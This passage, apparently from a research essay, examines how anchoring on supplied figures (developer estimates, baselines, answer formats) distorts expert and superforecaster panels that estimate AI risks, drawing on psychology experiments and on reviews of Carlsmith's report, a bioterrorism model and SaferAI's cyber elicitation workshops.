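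The meta-analysis found smaller anchoring effects, or none, for random numbers, numbers that people merely happen to see, and numbers that measure something else. A page number or a test score should therefore pull a probability estimate less than another probability does, such as the developer's figure or a baseline the organisers chose. Röseler and colleagues also saw anchoring disappear in a laboratory task in which people chose between two options instead of writing down a number.

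In the metastudy, precise anchors moved estimates about as far as round ones, so a developer that published 0.137% would probably not pull a panel much further than one that published 0.1%. More extreme anchors moved estimates further. This is a problem if a developer greatly understates a risk, because panelists ought to trust an implausibly low figure less.

### Expertise, payment and warnings

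The doctors in Iowa were trained to diagnose an embolism, yet a number unrelated to the patient moved their estimates by 30 points. Nobody with a stake in the answer had supplied that number, whereas a seller sets the asking price an estate agent sees and a developer provides the figure in a packet. The researchers had also chosen a disease that is notoriously hard to diagnose and made the description ambiguous on purpose. A doctor who could see the answer on an X-ray would presumably have ignored the anchor. AI risk panelists are more like the doctors in the experiment, since they may know a great deal about attacks and models without having seen the harm they are estimating.

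Plous tested a question much more like the ones AI risk panels answer. Between 1985 and 1987, he asked more than 2,000 people how likely a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Some first answered whether the chance was above or below 1%, others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%, and others saw no number. Compared with people who saw no number, those who saw the low number gave lower estimates and those who saw a high number gave higher ones. The effect didn't seem to depend on how familiar respondents were with nuclear issues or how concerned they were about war. The metastudy, by contrast, found less anchoring among people who felt they knew more about a question. Knowledge may help mainly when it narrows the range of plausible answers, and knowing a lot about nuclear strategy may not do that for the probability of a war that has never happened.

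Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to reduce anchoring much. Payoffs didn't change the effect of the wheel. Brewer and colleagues describe experiments in which Wilson and others offered $50 to the most accurate participant, which didn't reduce anchoring either. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, found weaker anchoring in studies with incentives, but its own experiment found no such difference. The experiment is better evidence, because studies that pay their participants may differ from other studies in many ways. Accountability also didn't reduce anchoring when Brewer and colleagues told some of their doctors that members of a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asked when the reviewers could contact them.

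Wilson's team also warned participants that the number would bias them and even told them in which direction, but neither warning removed the effect. Most later studies found the same. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) state their result in their title, *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. The replication record for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists a 2021 study by Kroworsch and colleagues in which warnings also failed for numbers that people generate themselves. Warning panelists about anchoring in the packet is therefore unlikely to help much.

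The "consider the opposite" instruction asks people to list reasons why the number might be wrong before they answer. If anchors work by bringing to mind evidence that fits them, this should help people recall the evidence that doesn't fit. The instruction is less obviously useful if anchors instead change how people use the answer scale. The metastudy found that debiasing reduced anchoring, which is more encouraging than the results for payments and plain warnings, but it doesn't establish how well this particular instruction would work on a panel.

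Plous suggests that people imagine a second anchor that is equally extreme in the opposite direction. For small probabilities, they would first need to agree on what "equally extreme" means. If a panelist's own view is 2% and the developer's figure is 0.1%, the opposite anchor is 3.9% on a percentage-point scale but about 29% on a log-odds scale. An organiser who mentioned 29% would introduce a new and much more alarming anchor. Listing reasons against the developer's figure is safer, but the figure may be good evidence, and a panelist who lists only those reasons could give it too little weight.

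No published experiment appears to have tested whether superforecasters, or other people trained in forecasting, resist anchors better than anyone else. Superforecasters often built their records on questions where they could look up past frequencies and later learn the result. A question about a catastrophe that nobody has observed offers neither advantage. Organisers also can't easily pick out people who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that existing measures don't reliably identify who is susceptible.

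### Recording an estimate first

The simplest countermeasure is to have panelists write down a probability before they see the developer's figure. They then read the figure and the reasoning behind it and give a second estimate, and the organisers keep both. Whichever explanation of anchoring is correct, the developer's figure cannot have influenced the first estimate unless the panelist had already come across it.

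The IDEA protocol already collects two private estimates, but panelists make the first one after reading the packet, so a developer's figure in the packet can affect both. To keep the figure from influencing the first estimate, the organisers would have to remove it from everything the panelists read beforehand, including test reports and summaries that repeat it. Moving it to a separate page wouldn't be enough, because in the metastudy a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect.

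If the organisers record each panelist's estimates before and after she reads the developer's figure, they can calculate how much weight she gave it. A panelist who goes from 2% to 1% after reading a figure of 0.1% has moved 23% of the way to that figure in log-odds. With only her final estimate, the organisers couldn't tell whether she had moved. They can also ask her why she moved, and compare her answer with what she believes about the developer's accuracy and bias.

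There seems to be no direct test of whether this rule makes a panel's final estimates more accurate. It keeps the figure from influencing the first estimate, but the figure can still pull the second one too far. The first estimate could also become an anchor, as the students' first few multiplications did. A panelist who has written 2% might then stay too close to it after reading a figure that deserves more weight. Organisers could report both estimates and try to explain the gap between them, instead of assuming that either is right.

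The rule also fails for panelists who have already seen the figure in the news. Organisers can ask panelists whether they have seen it when collecting the first estimate, and separately report the estimates of those who have.

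## Reviewers who re-estimate someone else's figure

House appraisers, judges and share analysts regularly re-estimate a number given to them by someone with a stake in the answer. A panel does the same when it reads a developer's figure. Two groups of reviewers have done something similar for AI risks. Reviewers whose estimates are close to the number they were given may have learned something from it, may want to keep a client happy, or may be anchored to it.

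### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's 5%

Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He split the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters would review the report and answer the same questions.

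Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them also AI experts, first worked on the questions alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could update their estimates one last time in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Working alone, 2022: median (range) | Final median, 2023 |
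|---|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI systems that plan and are strategically aware becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% (5–91.5%) | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% (20–100%) | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% (5–100%) | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 30% (0.001–100%) | 25% |
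| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% (0–70%) | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% (0.1–100%) | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% (0–15%) | 1% |

The ranges leave out a few answers that weren't single numbers, including one reviewer's overall estimate of "20% or around 0%".

The superforecasters' final answers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith's on the first three premises, with a product of 42% against his 21%, but far more optimistic on the last three, with a product of 0.5% against his 25%. Some of that gap concerns ethics rather than forecasting, because Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, their six medians would multiply to 0.5% instead of 0.2%. Their direct answer to the overall question was higher still, at 1%. The survey included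 a warning that multiplying many premises can push the total too low, which may explain the higher answer, although the product of a group's medians needn't match its median overall answer anyway.

The superforecasters' median estimate was 1%, a fifth of the author's, but this doesn't show that they were independent of him, because they all had the report and its 5% figure to hand. If they would have said 0.3% without the report, the figure moved them 42% of the way towards 5% in log-odds. If they would have said 1% anyway, it had no effect. If they would have said 3%, reading the report moved them away from its conclusion. We can't tell from the final median which of these happened.

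The 2022 reviewers had also read the report, so their answers can't show what reviewers would estimate without reading it. Between the two rounds, the median for every premise moved away from Carlsmith's figure, while the median for the overall risk moved towards it. By the second round, the group of superforecasters had changed and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the medians could have moved for reasons other than the report.

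Individual answers are no easier to interpret. One reviewer gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but put the overall risk at 5%, which is Carlsmith's figure. The reviewer may have anchored on that figure, distrusted the multiplication, or misread a premise. Another reviewer's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, but that reviewer's overall estimate was 15%, which anchoring on 5% can't explain.

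Carlsmith's figure didn't make reviewers agree. Twelve other reviewers, several of them philosophers and AI researchers, had filled in a very similar survey about the same report. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith's figure could still have influenced them substantially. If everyone had given his 5% a weight of 0.3, the spread in log-odds would have shrunk by 30%, and nobody knows how wide it would have been without his figure.

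The superforecasters probably weren't driven mainly by a wish to please their client, Open Philanthropy, since their estimate was well below its own analyst's. It also isn't clear which answer Open Philanthropy would have preferred. A developer seeking to release a model would usually prefer a low estimate, so the lack of visible deference here is weak evidence about how a panel paid by a developer would behave.

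### Reviewers of the GovAI bioterrorism model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a 0.15% annual probability that an individual or very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. He thinks this would rise to about 1.0% if AI systems could coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning. His model starts with the number of people with a given level of training, then accounts for the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

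Eleven reviewers (six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. GovAI's web summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives 0.1% and 0.6% as the author's own conclusion and adds that reviewers found similar medians. Someone who read only the summary could think the reviewers had matched his estimates exactly.

The reviewers had an earlier draft of Righetti's reasoning and an interactive version of his model. They estimated each input, saw the model's result, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work. Righetti acknowledges that this design gives reviewers more detailed information but may anchor them to it.

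The two sides also agreed less than the headline suggests. These are the estimates without AI help and with it, for Righetti and for the median subject-matter expert:

| Quantity | Righetti | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 → 981,000 | 75,000 → 350,000 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

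A decision about safeguards depends on how much risk AI adds, and the estimates differ widely on this. Righetti estimates that AI raises expected deaths sevenfold, while the median expert's figures imply a 40% increase. At the $8.75 million per life that he uses, the extra deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion a year on his figures and about $18 billion on the experts'. The estimates look close partly because they are all so uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI-assisted probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, and on some inputs individual reviewers' ranges didn't overlap.

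The reviewers could also have influenced Righetti. They were told in their instructions that he would revise the report in light of their feedback, and the published comparison uses his final estimates. Some of the agreement may therefore come from Righetti moving towards the reviewers, so it is a poor test of his original numbers.

The closest thing to a comparison group is a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, whose 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters hadn't seen Righetti's estimates or reasoning. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. Righetti's reviewers gave lower numbers, but they also had a narrower question. His model covers only deliberate attacks by very small groups, while the survey's wording also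 includes laboratory accidents, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to his report.

The survey wasn't fully independent of his work, either. He used its data for several of his model's inputs, although he writes that he didn't know its median for the overall risk. His five superforecasters had also taken part in it, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute recommended them. Each had already thought about a related question without seeing his figures, so comparing each person's answers in the two exercises would be more informative than comparing group medians.

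Righetti's instructions contained a partial remedy. He asked reviewers to spend about ten minutes on "flash" estimates of the number of capable people and the likelihood of an attack, after an opening section but before the long section on the evidence for each input. If the opening section left out his numbers, these estimates would show each reviewer's initial view. But they would still be ten-minute guesses, so a reviewer whose estimates later changed a lot might simply have learned a lot from the evidence.

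Righetti also contacted reviewers whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies and let them revise those answers. This is sensible quality control, but an author is more likely to notice errors in answers that surprise him than in answers that agree with him. When a panel assesses a developer's model, the organisers should check the answers and contact panellists themselves, without involving the developer.

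### House appraisers and the contract price

Someone who buys a home in the United States with a mortgage needs an independent appraisal so the lender knows what the house is worth as collateral. The appraiser already knows the contract price the buyer and seller have agreed on. The sale can go ahead if the appraisal is at or above that price, but a lower appraisal can force the buyer to make a larger down payment, renegotiate or end the sale.

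In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) found that fewer than 4% of 17 million home-purchase loans guaranteed by the mortgage company Fannie Mae between 1992 and 2015 had an appraisal below the purchase price. On its own, this finding has the same weakness as the AI reviews, because the appraisers may have agreed with the price for good reasons. Buyers also sometimes negotiate a price down to match a low appraisal.

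The researchers compared appraisals of 8,533 foreclosed homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, with no alterations in between. Fannie Mae hired the first appraiser to help market the house, before there was a contract. The second worked for the buyer's lender and knew the contract price. After adjusting for changes in local house prices, the second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average. The published version of *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* reports a gap of 4.2% to 8.3%. According to Real Estate Decoded's *Your Lender's Appraisal is Likely 4% Too High*, a blog post about the study, 45% of the first appraisals were at or above the eventual contract price, compared with 93% of the second.

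An appraiser picks recent sales of similar houses, adjusts their prices for differences such as size and condition, and decides how much weight to give each. Eriksen and colleagues found that appraisers who knew the contract price picked more expensive comparisons and adjusted them upwards more, especially when the comparisons had sold for less than the contract price. When a plain average would have fallen short of that price, these appraisers gave more weight to the expensive houses. In *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019), the weighting was the main source of bias and brought an additional 23% of appraisals to the contract price or above.

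AI risk panelists make similar choices when they decide which past attacks resemble the one in question, how much to adjust for a new model's abilities and which cases to weight most heavily. Each choice could look reasonable in a panelist's written explanation, but together they could still lead her to the developer's figure. Before showing panelists the figure, organisers could ask them to choose and weight their comparison cases and give a first probability. The organisers could then see whether panelists changed those choices afterwards.

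Some of the appraisers' movement was probably warranted, because a contract price is what someone has agreed to pay and so is good evidence of what a house is worth. But Eriksen and colleagues found that the adjustments mostly went up, towards the contract price or past it, which suggests that appraisers were avoiding a valuation that could end the sale. If they were only learning from the price, those who would otherwise have valued a house above it should have come down about as readily as the others went up. Anchoring would also have pulled valuations towards the price from both sides.

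Other evidence points to the client relationship too. Before 2009, lenders could pick their appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost work after valuing a house below the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues found more bias when the appraiser often worked with the loan officer or estate agent involved. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* describes appraisers who reported the same comparison house differently in different appraisals. Some seem to have understated its features when the contract price looked too high, which made the house being appraised look more valuable by contrast. Misreported features are harder to explain as unconscious anchoring on the contract price.

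Rules introduced in 2009 barred lenders from influencing appraisers and kept lending staff out of ordering appraisals. The share of appraisals at or above the purchase price fell from 98% in 2007 to about 94% in 2009, but by 2015 it had mostly returned to its usual level. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, still found bias in appraisals from 2015 and 2016. The rules still let appraisers see the contract price, and appraisers could still guess what everyone involved wanted.

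Whether client pressure acts on an AI panel depends on who chooses and pays its members, and on what they hope to get from the developer later, such as consulting work or access to unreleased models. Anonymous answers help only if the developer can't work out who gave them. Organisers who record panelists' first estimates can also check which ones move towards the developer's figure. Anchoring would pull estimates towards it from above and below, while client pressure would mostly affect those above it. This test will often be weak because few panelists are likely to start below a very low developer figure.

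A figure can influence appraisers' estimates even when there is no client. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and real estate agents tour a house and then estimate its value. The researchers varied the listing price in the information they handed out, and both groups gave higher valuations when the listing price was higher. The agents had no stake in a sale, and they had seen the house themselves. In a more recent study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, the anchoring index for real estate agents was 67%, meaning that a $10,000 difference in the listing price changed their answers by about $6,700. The index for the wheel of fortune was 36%.

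These experiments don't isolate anchoring completely. A listing price is normally some evidence of what a house is worth, and the agents had no reason to suspect that a researcher had made this one up, so trusting it somewhat was reasonable. A panelist who reads a developer's figure is in much the same position, except that an agent has seen hundreds of listing prices and the sale prices that followed, and she knows less about how developers' figures usually compare with the truth.

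### Judges and the prosecutor's demand

At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor asks for a particular sentence. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) cites studies of court files in which judges gave these demands a lot of weight. Prosecutors know the law and the case, so judges may have good reason to listen. To test whether the number alone has an effect, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran experiments in which the number carried no information.

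In one of them, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The file included expert opinions, witness statements and the relevant passages of the penal code. Participants then saw a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told the number was random. They said whether it was too high, too low or about right, and passed sentence. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences.

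Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in another experiment junior lawyers rolled dice to set the demand themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce the same two numbers. When asked, 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, but those with the high roll again gave longer sentences. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), which describes these experiments, also reports that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect.

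The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a secondary summary, reports that prison sentences were 28%, 50% and 60% longer in three studies of prosecutors' demands, and 32% longer after a journalist's question. Englich describes an experiment in which a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be above or below one year, or above or below three. If the 32% comes from that experiment, tripling the number lengthened sentences by about a third, a log-scale index of 0.25. At that rate, a developer that cut its published odds to a tenth would cut a panel's odds by a little under half. This is only a rough guide, because a prison sentence isn't a probability and the judges weren't estimating anything that could turn out true or false.

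The lawyers in the dice experiment faced no client pressure and the number gave them no real information, so the number alone must have influenced them. A number should affect an AI panel in the same way. The effect may be stronger there, because the penal code limits the sentences a judge can consider and nothing similar limits a panelist's probability. However, a panelist may spend hours on the evidence and then discuss it with colleagues, while participants in these experiments read a short file and decided alone.

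The lawyers' answers about relevance also suggest that panelists can't reliably tell whether a figure has anchored them. A panelist may sincerely say that she ignored the developer's figure when it did influence her. Her confidence isn't good evidence that she ignored it, because in Englich's account, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt much more certain of their judgements.

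Who supplies a number may matter less than one would hope. When a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor, experienced trial judges still moved strongly towards the student's demand. Telling a panel that a figure comes from the company's marketing department might therefore not stop the figure from swaying them. There is still reason to name the source, since panelists need it to work out how far they ought to move.

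Englich reports that defence lawyers, who have good reason to resist the prosecutor's demand, still shift their own recommendations towards it, apparently without noticing. She suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first. Organisers of an AI panel may ask a critic to respond to the developer's estimate and put both in the briefing packet. If the critic reads the developer's estimate of 0.1% first, he may answer 1% when he would otherwise have said 3%. Asking for his estimate before he sees the developer's would avoid this.

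Even an independent opposing figure may not cancel the effect of the first. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises research in which counter-anchors worked to some extent but couldn't substantially reduce the effect of the main anchor. It also notes that absurdly high demands may work less well than high ones, although they still have an effect. A developer that wanted to move a panel's estimate as far as possible might therefore do better with a believable low figure than with a risk of one in a billion.

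### Share analysts and earnings guidance

Share analysts forecast companies' profits for investors. Many companies also publish earnings guidance, their own forecast of profits for the coming quarter or year, and analysts read it before updating their forecasts. Of the professionals considered here, analysts are the most like a panel reading a developer's figure, because the company knows things about itself that outsiders can't see and has a stake in what they conclude.

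An analyst who moves her forecast toward a company's guidance may be learning from it, since the managers have seen orders and costs that she hasn't. She may also want to stay on good terms with them because they decide whether to return her calls, and the guidance could anchor her as any number might. As with a panel, her revised forecast alone doesn't show how much each of these influenced her.

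A company's managers may want a high forecast to support the share price now, or a low one that they can beat when they report. An analyst who assumed that guidance was always too optimistic could therefore correct it in the wrong direction. AI developers' risk estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, but a developer that wanted to advertise its model's power, or to encourage rules that would burden its competitors, might have reason to emphasise the danger.

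Unlike a panel, the analyst soon learns the correct figure. If a company's profits have come in about 5% above its guidance for twelve quarters in a row, she can add 5% to the next figure, and she has a fair idea of the guidance's typical error. The weighting formula uses the same two quantities, the developer's bias and typical error, but AI panels have to guess them. She can also check whether moving more or less towards the guidance would have made her past forecasts more accurate.

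If the company changes its habits once analysts catch on, they will see this in the results within a few quarters.

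## Baselines, reference events and answer scales

Panel organisers give panellists numbers, such as the current value of some quantity, a few familiar risks for comparison, or a scale to answer on. Unlike companies that issue guidance or prosecutors who demand sentences, organisers usually don't want a particular answer, but their numbers can also move estimates, sometimes by a lot.

### Percentages and one-in-X answers

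The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers didn't look unusual, since they fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%).

In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute changed the question format. It first showed them ten reference events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

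The median estimate for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000. In log-odds it moved by 13.3, ten times the gap between the answers of the Iowa doctors who had seen 1% and those who had seen 90%. The two medians can't both be what the typical graduate believed. The examples of coins, lightning and presidents had nothing to do with AI, so they gave the graduates no new evidence about the risk. They may have helped people grasp how small a probability can be, in which case the second answer was the better one.

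The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for extinction from AI was two-fifths of the median for all extinction in the first survey and half of it in the second. This fits Frederick and Mochon's idea that anchors change how people use the answer scale. It also suggests that a panel's ranking of risks may stay the same even when a change of format makes its probabilities useless.

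The institute changed two things at once, the examples and the format:

| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2% | no data |
| Ten examples, some very rare | no data | 1 in 30 million |

Either the examples or the answer format could explain most of the difference. The examples included several tiny probabilities, which may have acted as low anchors. The format alone could matter because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections, where the answer is between 5% and 95%, and "1 in X" in contexts such as lotteries. A large X is also easier to type than the equivalent percentage, which for 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%. Testing the two missing combinations of examples and format would separate these explanations. A fifth group could answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as rolling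 a five with a die. The graduates had also already answered once, and being asked again may have led some of them to reconsider.

In an exchange beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member writing in a personal capacity said that the size of the format's effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks, which the format would influence less, and because superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than educated members of the public.

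Both reasons are plausible, and experts do give answers below 1% when they answer in percentages. The median LEAP expert gave 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 in the slow world. However, a critic in the same exchange pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the second format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. This would almost eliminate the two groups' disagreement about AI, which was larger than their disagreement about any other risk in the tournament.

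The staff member added that forecasting low probabilities was very little studied and that the institute had a project under way to change that. The project does not appear to have published any result showing how experts or superforecasters answer when given both formats. The comparison would be easy to run. Organisers could ask each panelist for a percentage and, some days later, for a "1 in X" figure. If the two answers conflict, they could show her both and ask which she stands by.

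The format also affects the result when organisers combine answers. If three panelists say 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the average of their probabilities is 3.4%. Averaging the denominators instead gives 1 in 33,670, or 0.003%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 0.1%. The institute reported medians, which avoid this problem when the number of answers is odd, because the same person's answer is in the middle in either format.

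### The Cybench workshop

A panel that estimates how much AI adds to a risk usually receives a baseline level for that risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop run by SaferAI, a research organisation. The experts estimated the probability that a cybercrime group attacking a large company would succeed in creating malware with a language model's help.

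The panelists worked through five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. For each task, they assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

The organisers told everyone that the group's chance of success without a model was 25%. This number was an uncertain estimate by a panel of professional forecasters in another study, which hadn't been released yet, but the organisers presented it as a fixed baseline in the new panel's packet.

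Nine experts attended. Two left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two others who had misread the question. The appendix lists answers from seven people, five of whom completed all five tasks. These are their final estimates:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
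| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Of the 29 final estimates, 12 are within five percentage points of 25%, and none is below it. Eight of those came from Group B, which gave only 12 estimates in all. One expert's first answer for Network Tools was 25.1%. Nobody would reach so precise a figure by thinking about malware from scratch, so this expert must have started from the 25% baseline and added 0.1 percentage points.

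The experts had good reason to start from 25%, because the organisers had given that as the probability of success without AI help and asked for the probability with it. A model's help is unlikely to make criminals worse at writing malware, so 25% was close to a logical minimum. The experts could also use the figure to infer how skilled the attackers were. One reasoned that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills that the easiest task tested, and answered 28%. Estimates near 25% could therefore reflect either a sound judgement that weak models add little or too small an adjustment from the number supplied, and the table does not show which.

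An arm without the 25% baseline would have helped to tell these apart. Its members would first have estimated the group's chances without a model, then with each of the five hypothetical models. If they had said 24% without a model and 27% with one that could solve only the easiest task, the supplied baseline would have had little effect on the answers. If they had said 5% and 8%, the added risk would still be three points, but the supplied baseline would have set the level of every published estimate.

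Two more arms, with baselines of 10% and 40%, would show how experts use the baseline they are given. Group B's final answer for the hardest task was 38%, which is 13 points above the 25% baseline, or 1.8 times its odds. With a baseline of 10%, experts who add 13 points would answer 23%, those who multiply the odds by 1.8 would answer 17%, and those who ignore the baseline would still answer 38%. A gap between these arms wouldn't by itself prove anchoring, because a true baseline, unlike the wheel of fortune, should move the answer. The organisers would also need to know what each expert believed about the unaided chance beforehand, and how much she trusted the forecasters who had estimated it.

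Without a shared baseline, experts may picture different scenarios. Participants asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had to succeed and how good they were at using language models. An expert who pictures a strong security team will give a lower probability than one who pictures a weak team, even if they agree completely about AI. A shared baseline of 25% partly reduces this problem by giving everyone a rough idea of how hard the job is. It would be better to settle the questions about defences and time first, then collect private baselines, and then reveal the forecasters' number.

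The two groups shared a baseline, but their estimates had diverged by the hardest task. Group A averaged 28% for the easiest task and 72% for the hardest, while Group B averaged 27% and 38%. With everything else in a risk model unchanged, Group A's answer for the hardest task would multiply expected damage by 2.9 and Group B's by only 1.5. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves complex tasks would help them a great deal. Group B argued that such tasks are isolated puzzles while real malware development is messy, and that few people know how to use a model well for it.

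The experts mostly agreed on the first and easiest task. Before any discussion, six of the seven gave between 25% and 35%, and the seventh came down from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. By the second task, even the private first estimates differed between the groups, ranging from 35% to 55% in Group A and from 25.1% to 30% in Group B. The groups were tiny, and the organisers had split colleagues between them instead of assigning people at random, so chance may explain part of the gap. Some participants also felt that taking the tasks in order of rising difficulty pushed their estimates up.

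The wording of the task descriptions may also have influenced the experts. The organisers drafted them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed them. In the descriptions, the easiest task requires "basic shell script reading", while the hardest involves a "sophisticated" firewall and "advanced" techniques for getting past it. One expert in Group A called the fourth task "very impressive", admitted to not understanding every stage of it, and answered 60%. An expert in that position has to rely on the description to judge how far above the baseline their estimate should be.

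Murray and Papadatos's team suggest using the results to make indicative estimates for future models from those models' Cybench scores. If the 25% figure shifted the experts' answers, it would also shift the estimates for models that didn't exist at the time of the workshop.

### Baselines in the ransomware study

SaferAI later extended the method to whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models and asked nine cybersecurity experts to make estimates for one of them, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. That model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make in each of two rounds.

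The researchers assembled the baselines from case studies, press reports, government and police data, and figures from consultancies and companies that sell security products. Most of the data came from before criminals used AI widely. One specialist reviewed each model, and the researchers typically accepted the specialist's suggested changes. These baselines were much better supported than a random number, but some came from companies that may profit when cybercrime looks common, and one reviewer could easily miss an error.

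The baselines also determined which questions the experts answered. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about factors with a baseline probability of 85% or more. This makes sense if the baseline is right, because AI can't raise a 90% chance of success by much. But if the baseline were 90% and the true chance were 50%, AI could double the chance of success, and the researchers wouldn't have asked the panel about it.

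An expert can also reject a baseline without the organisers realising it. One participant gave a value for one factor that was a third of the baseline. The researchers thought the expert had apparently ignored the baseline, but the expert may have disagreed with it. Suppose the baseline was 30 attackers, and the expert believed the real number was 5 and that AI would double it. The expert would answer 10, and the risk model would show AI reducing the number of attackers by two-thirds. Asking for the baseline and the multiplier separately would have preserved the expert's view that AI doubles the number.

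If the baselines for all ten factors were 20% too high, the expected damage would be about six times too high, because the factors multiply. But if experts estimate AI's effect as a multiple of the baseline, the error inflates the damage with and without AI equally, so the ratio stays the same. A finding that AI doubles the damage therefore depends less on the baselines than a finding that it adds $10 million a year. Multiples don't always work for probabilities, since a baseline of 60% can't double. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

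The answer scale may also have made the experts look more united on some factors than on others. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The researchers point out that this could be because a probability can't exceed 100%. An expert who thinks AI will transform a step with a 50% baseline can at most double that probability, but she could multiply the number of attackers by twenty. Experts who give similar probabilities may therefore still disagree widely about how much AI helps.

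### Dividing probability among boxes

Some surveys ask panelists to divide 100% among several outcomes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that people's answers lean towards equal shares for every listed outcome. The probability panelists give an event can therefore depend on how the organisers divide up the possibilities, which Fox and Clemen call partition dependence. They suggest that people start with equal shares, an "ignorance prior", and adjust too little, as in Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring. A list of outcomes can therefore anchor answers even when nobody states a number.

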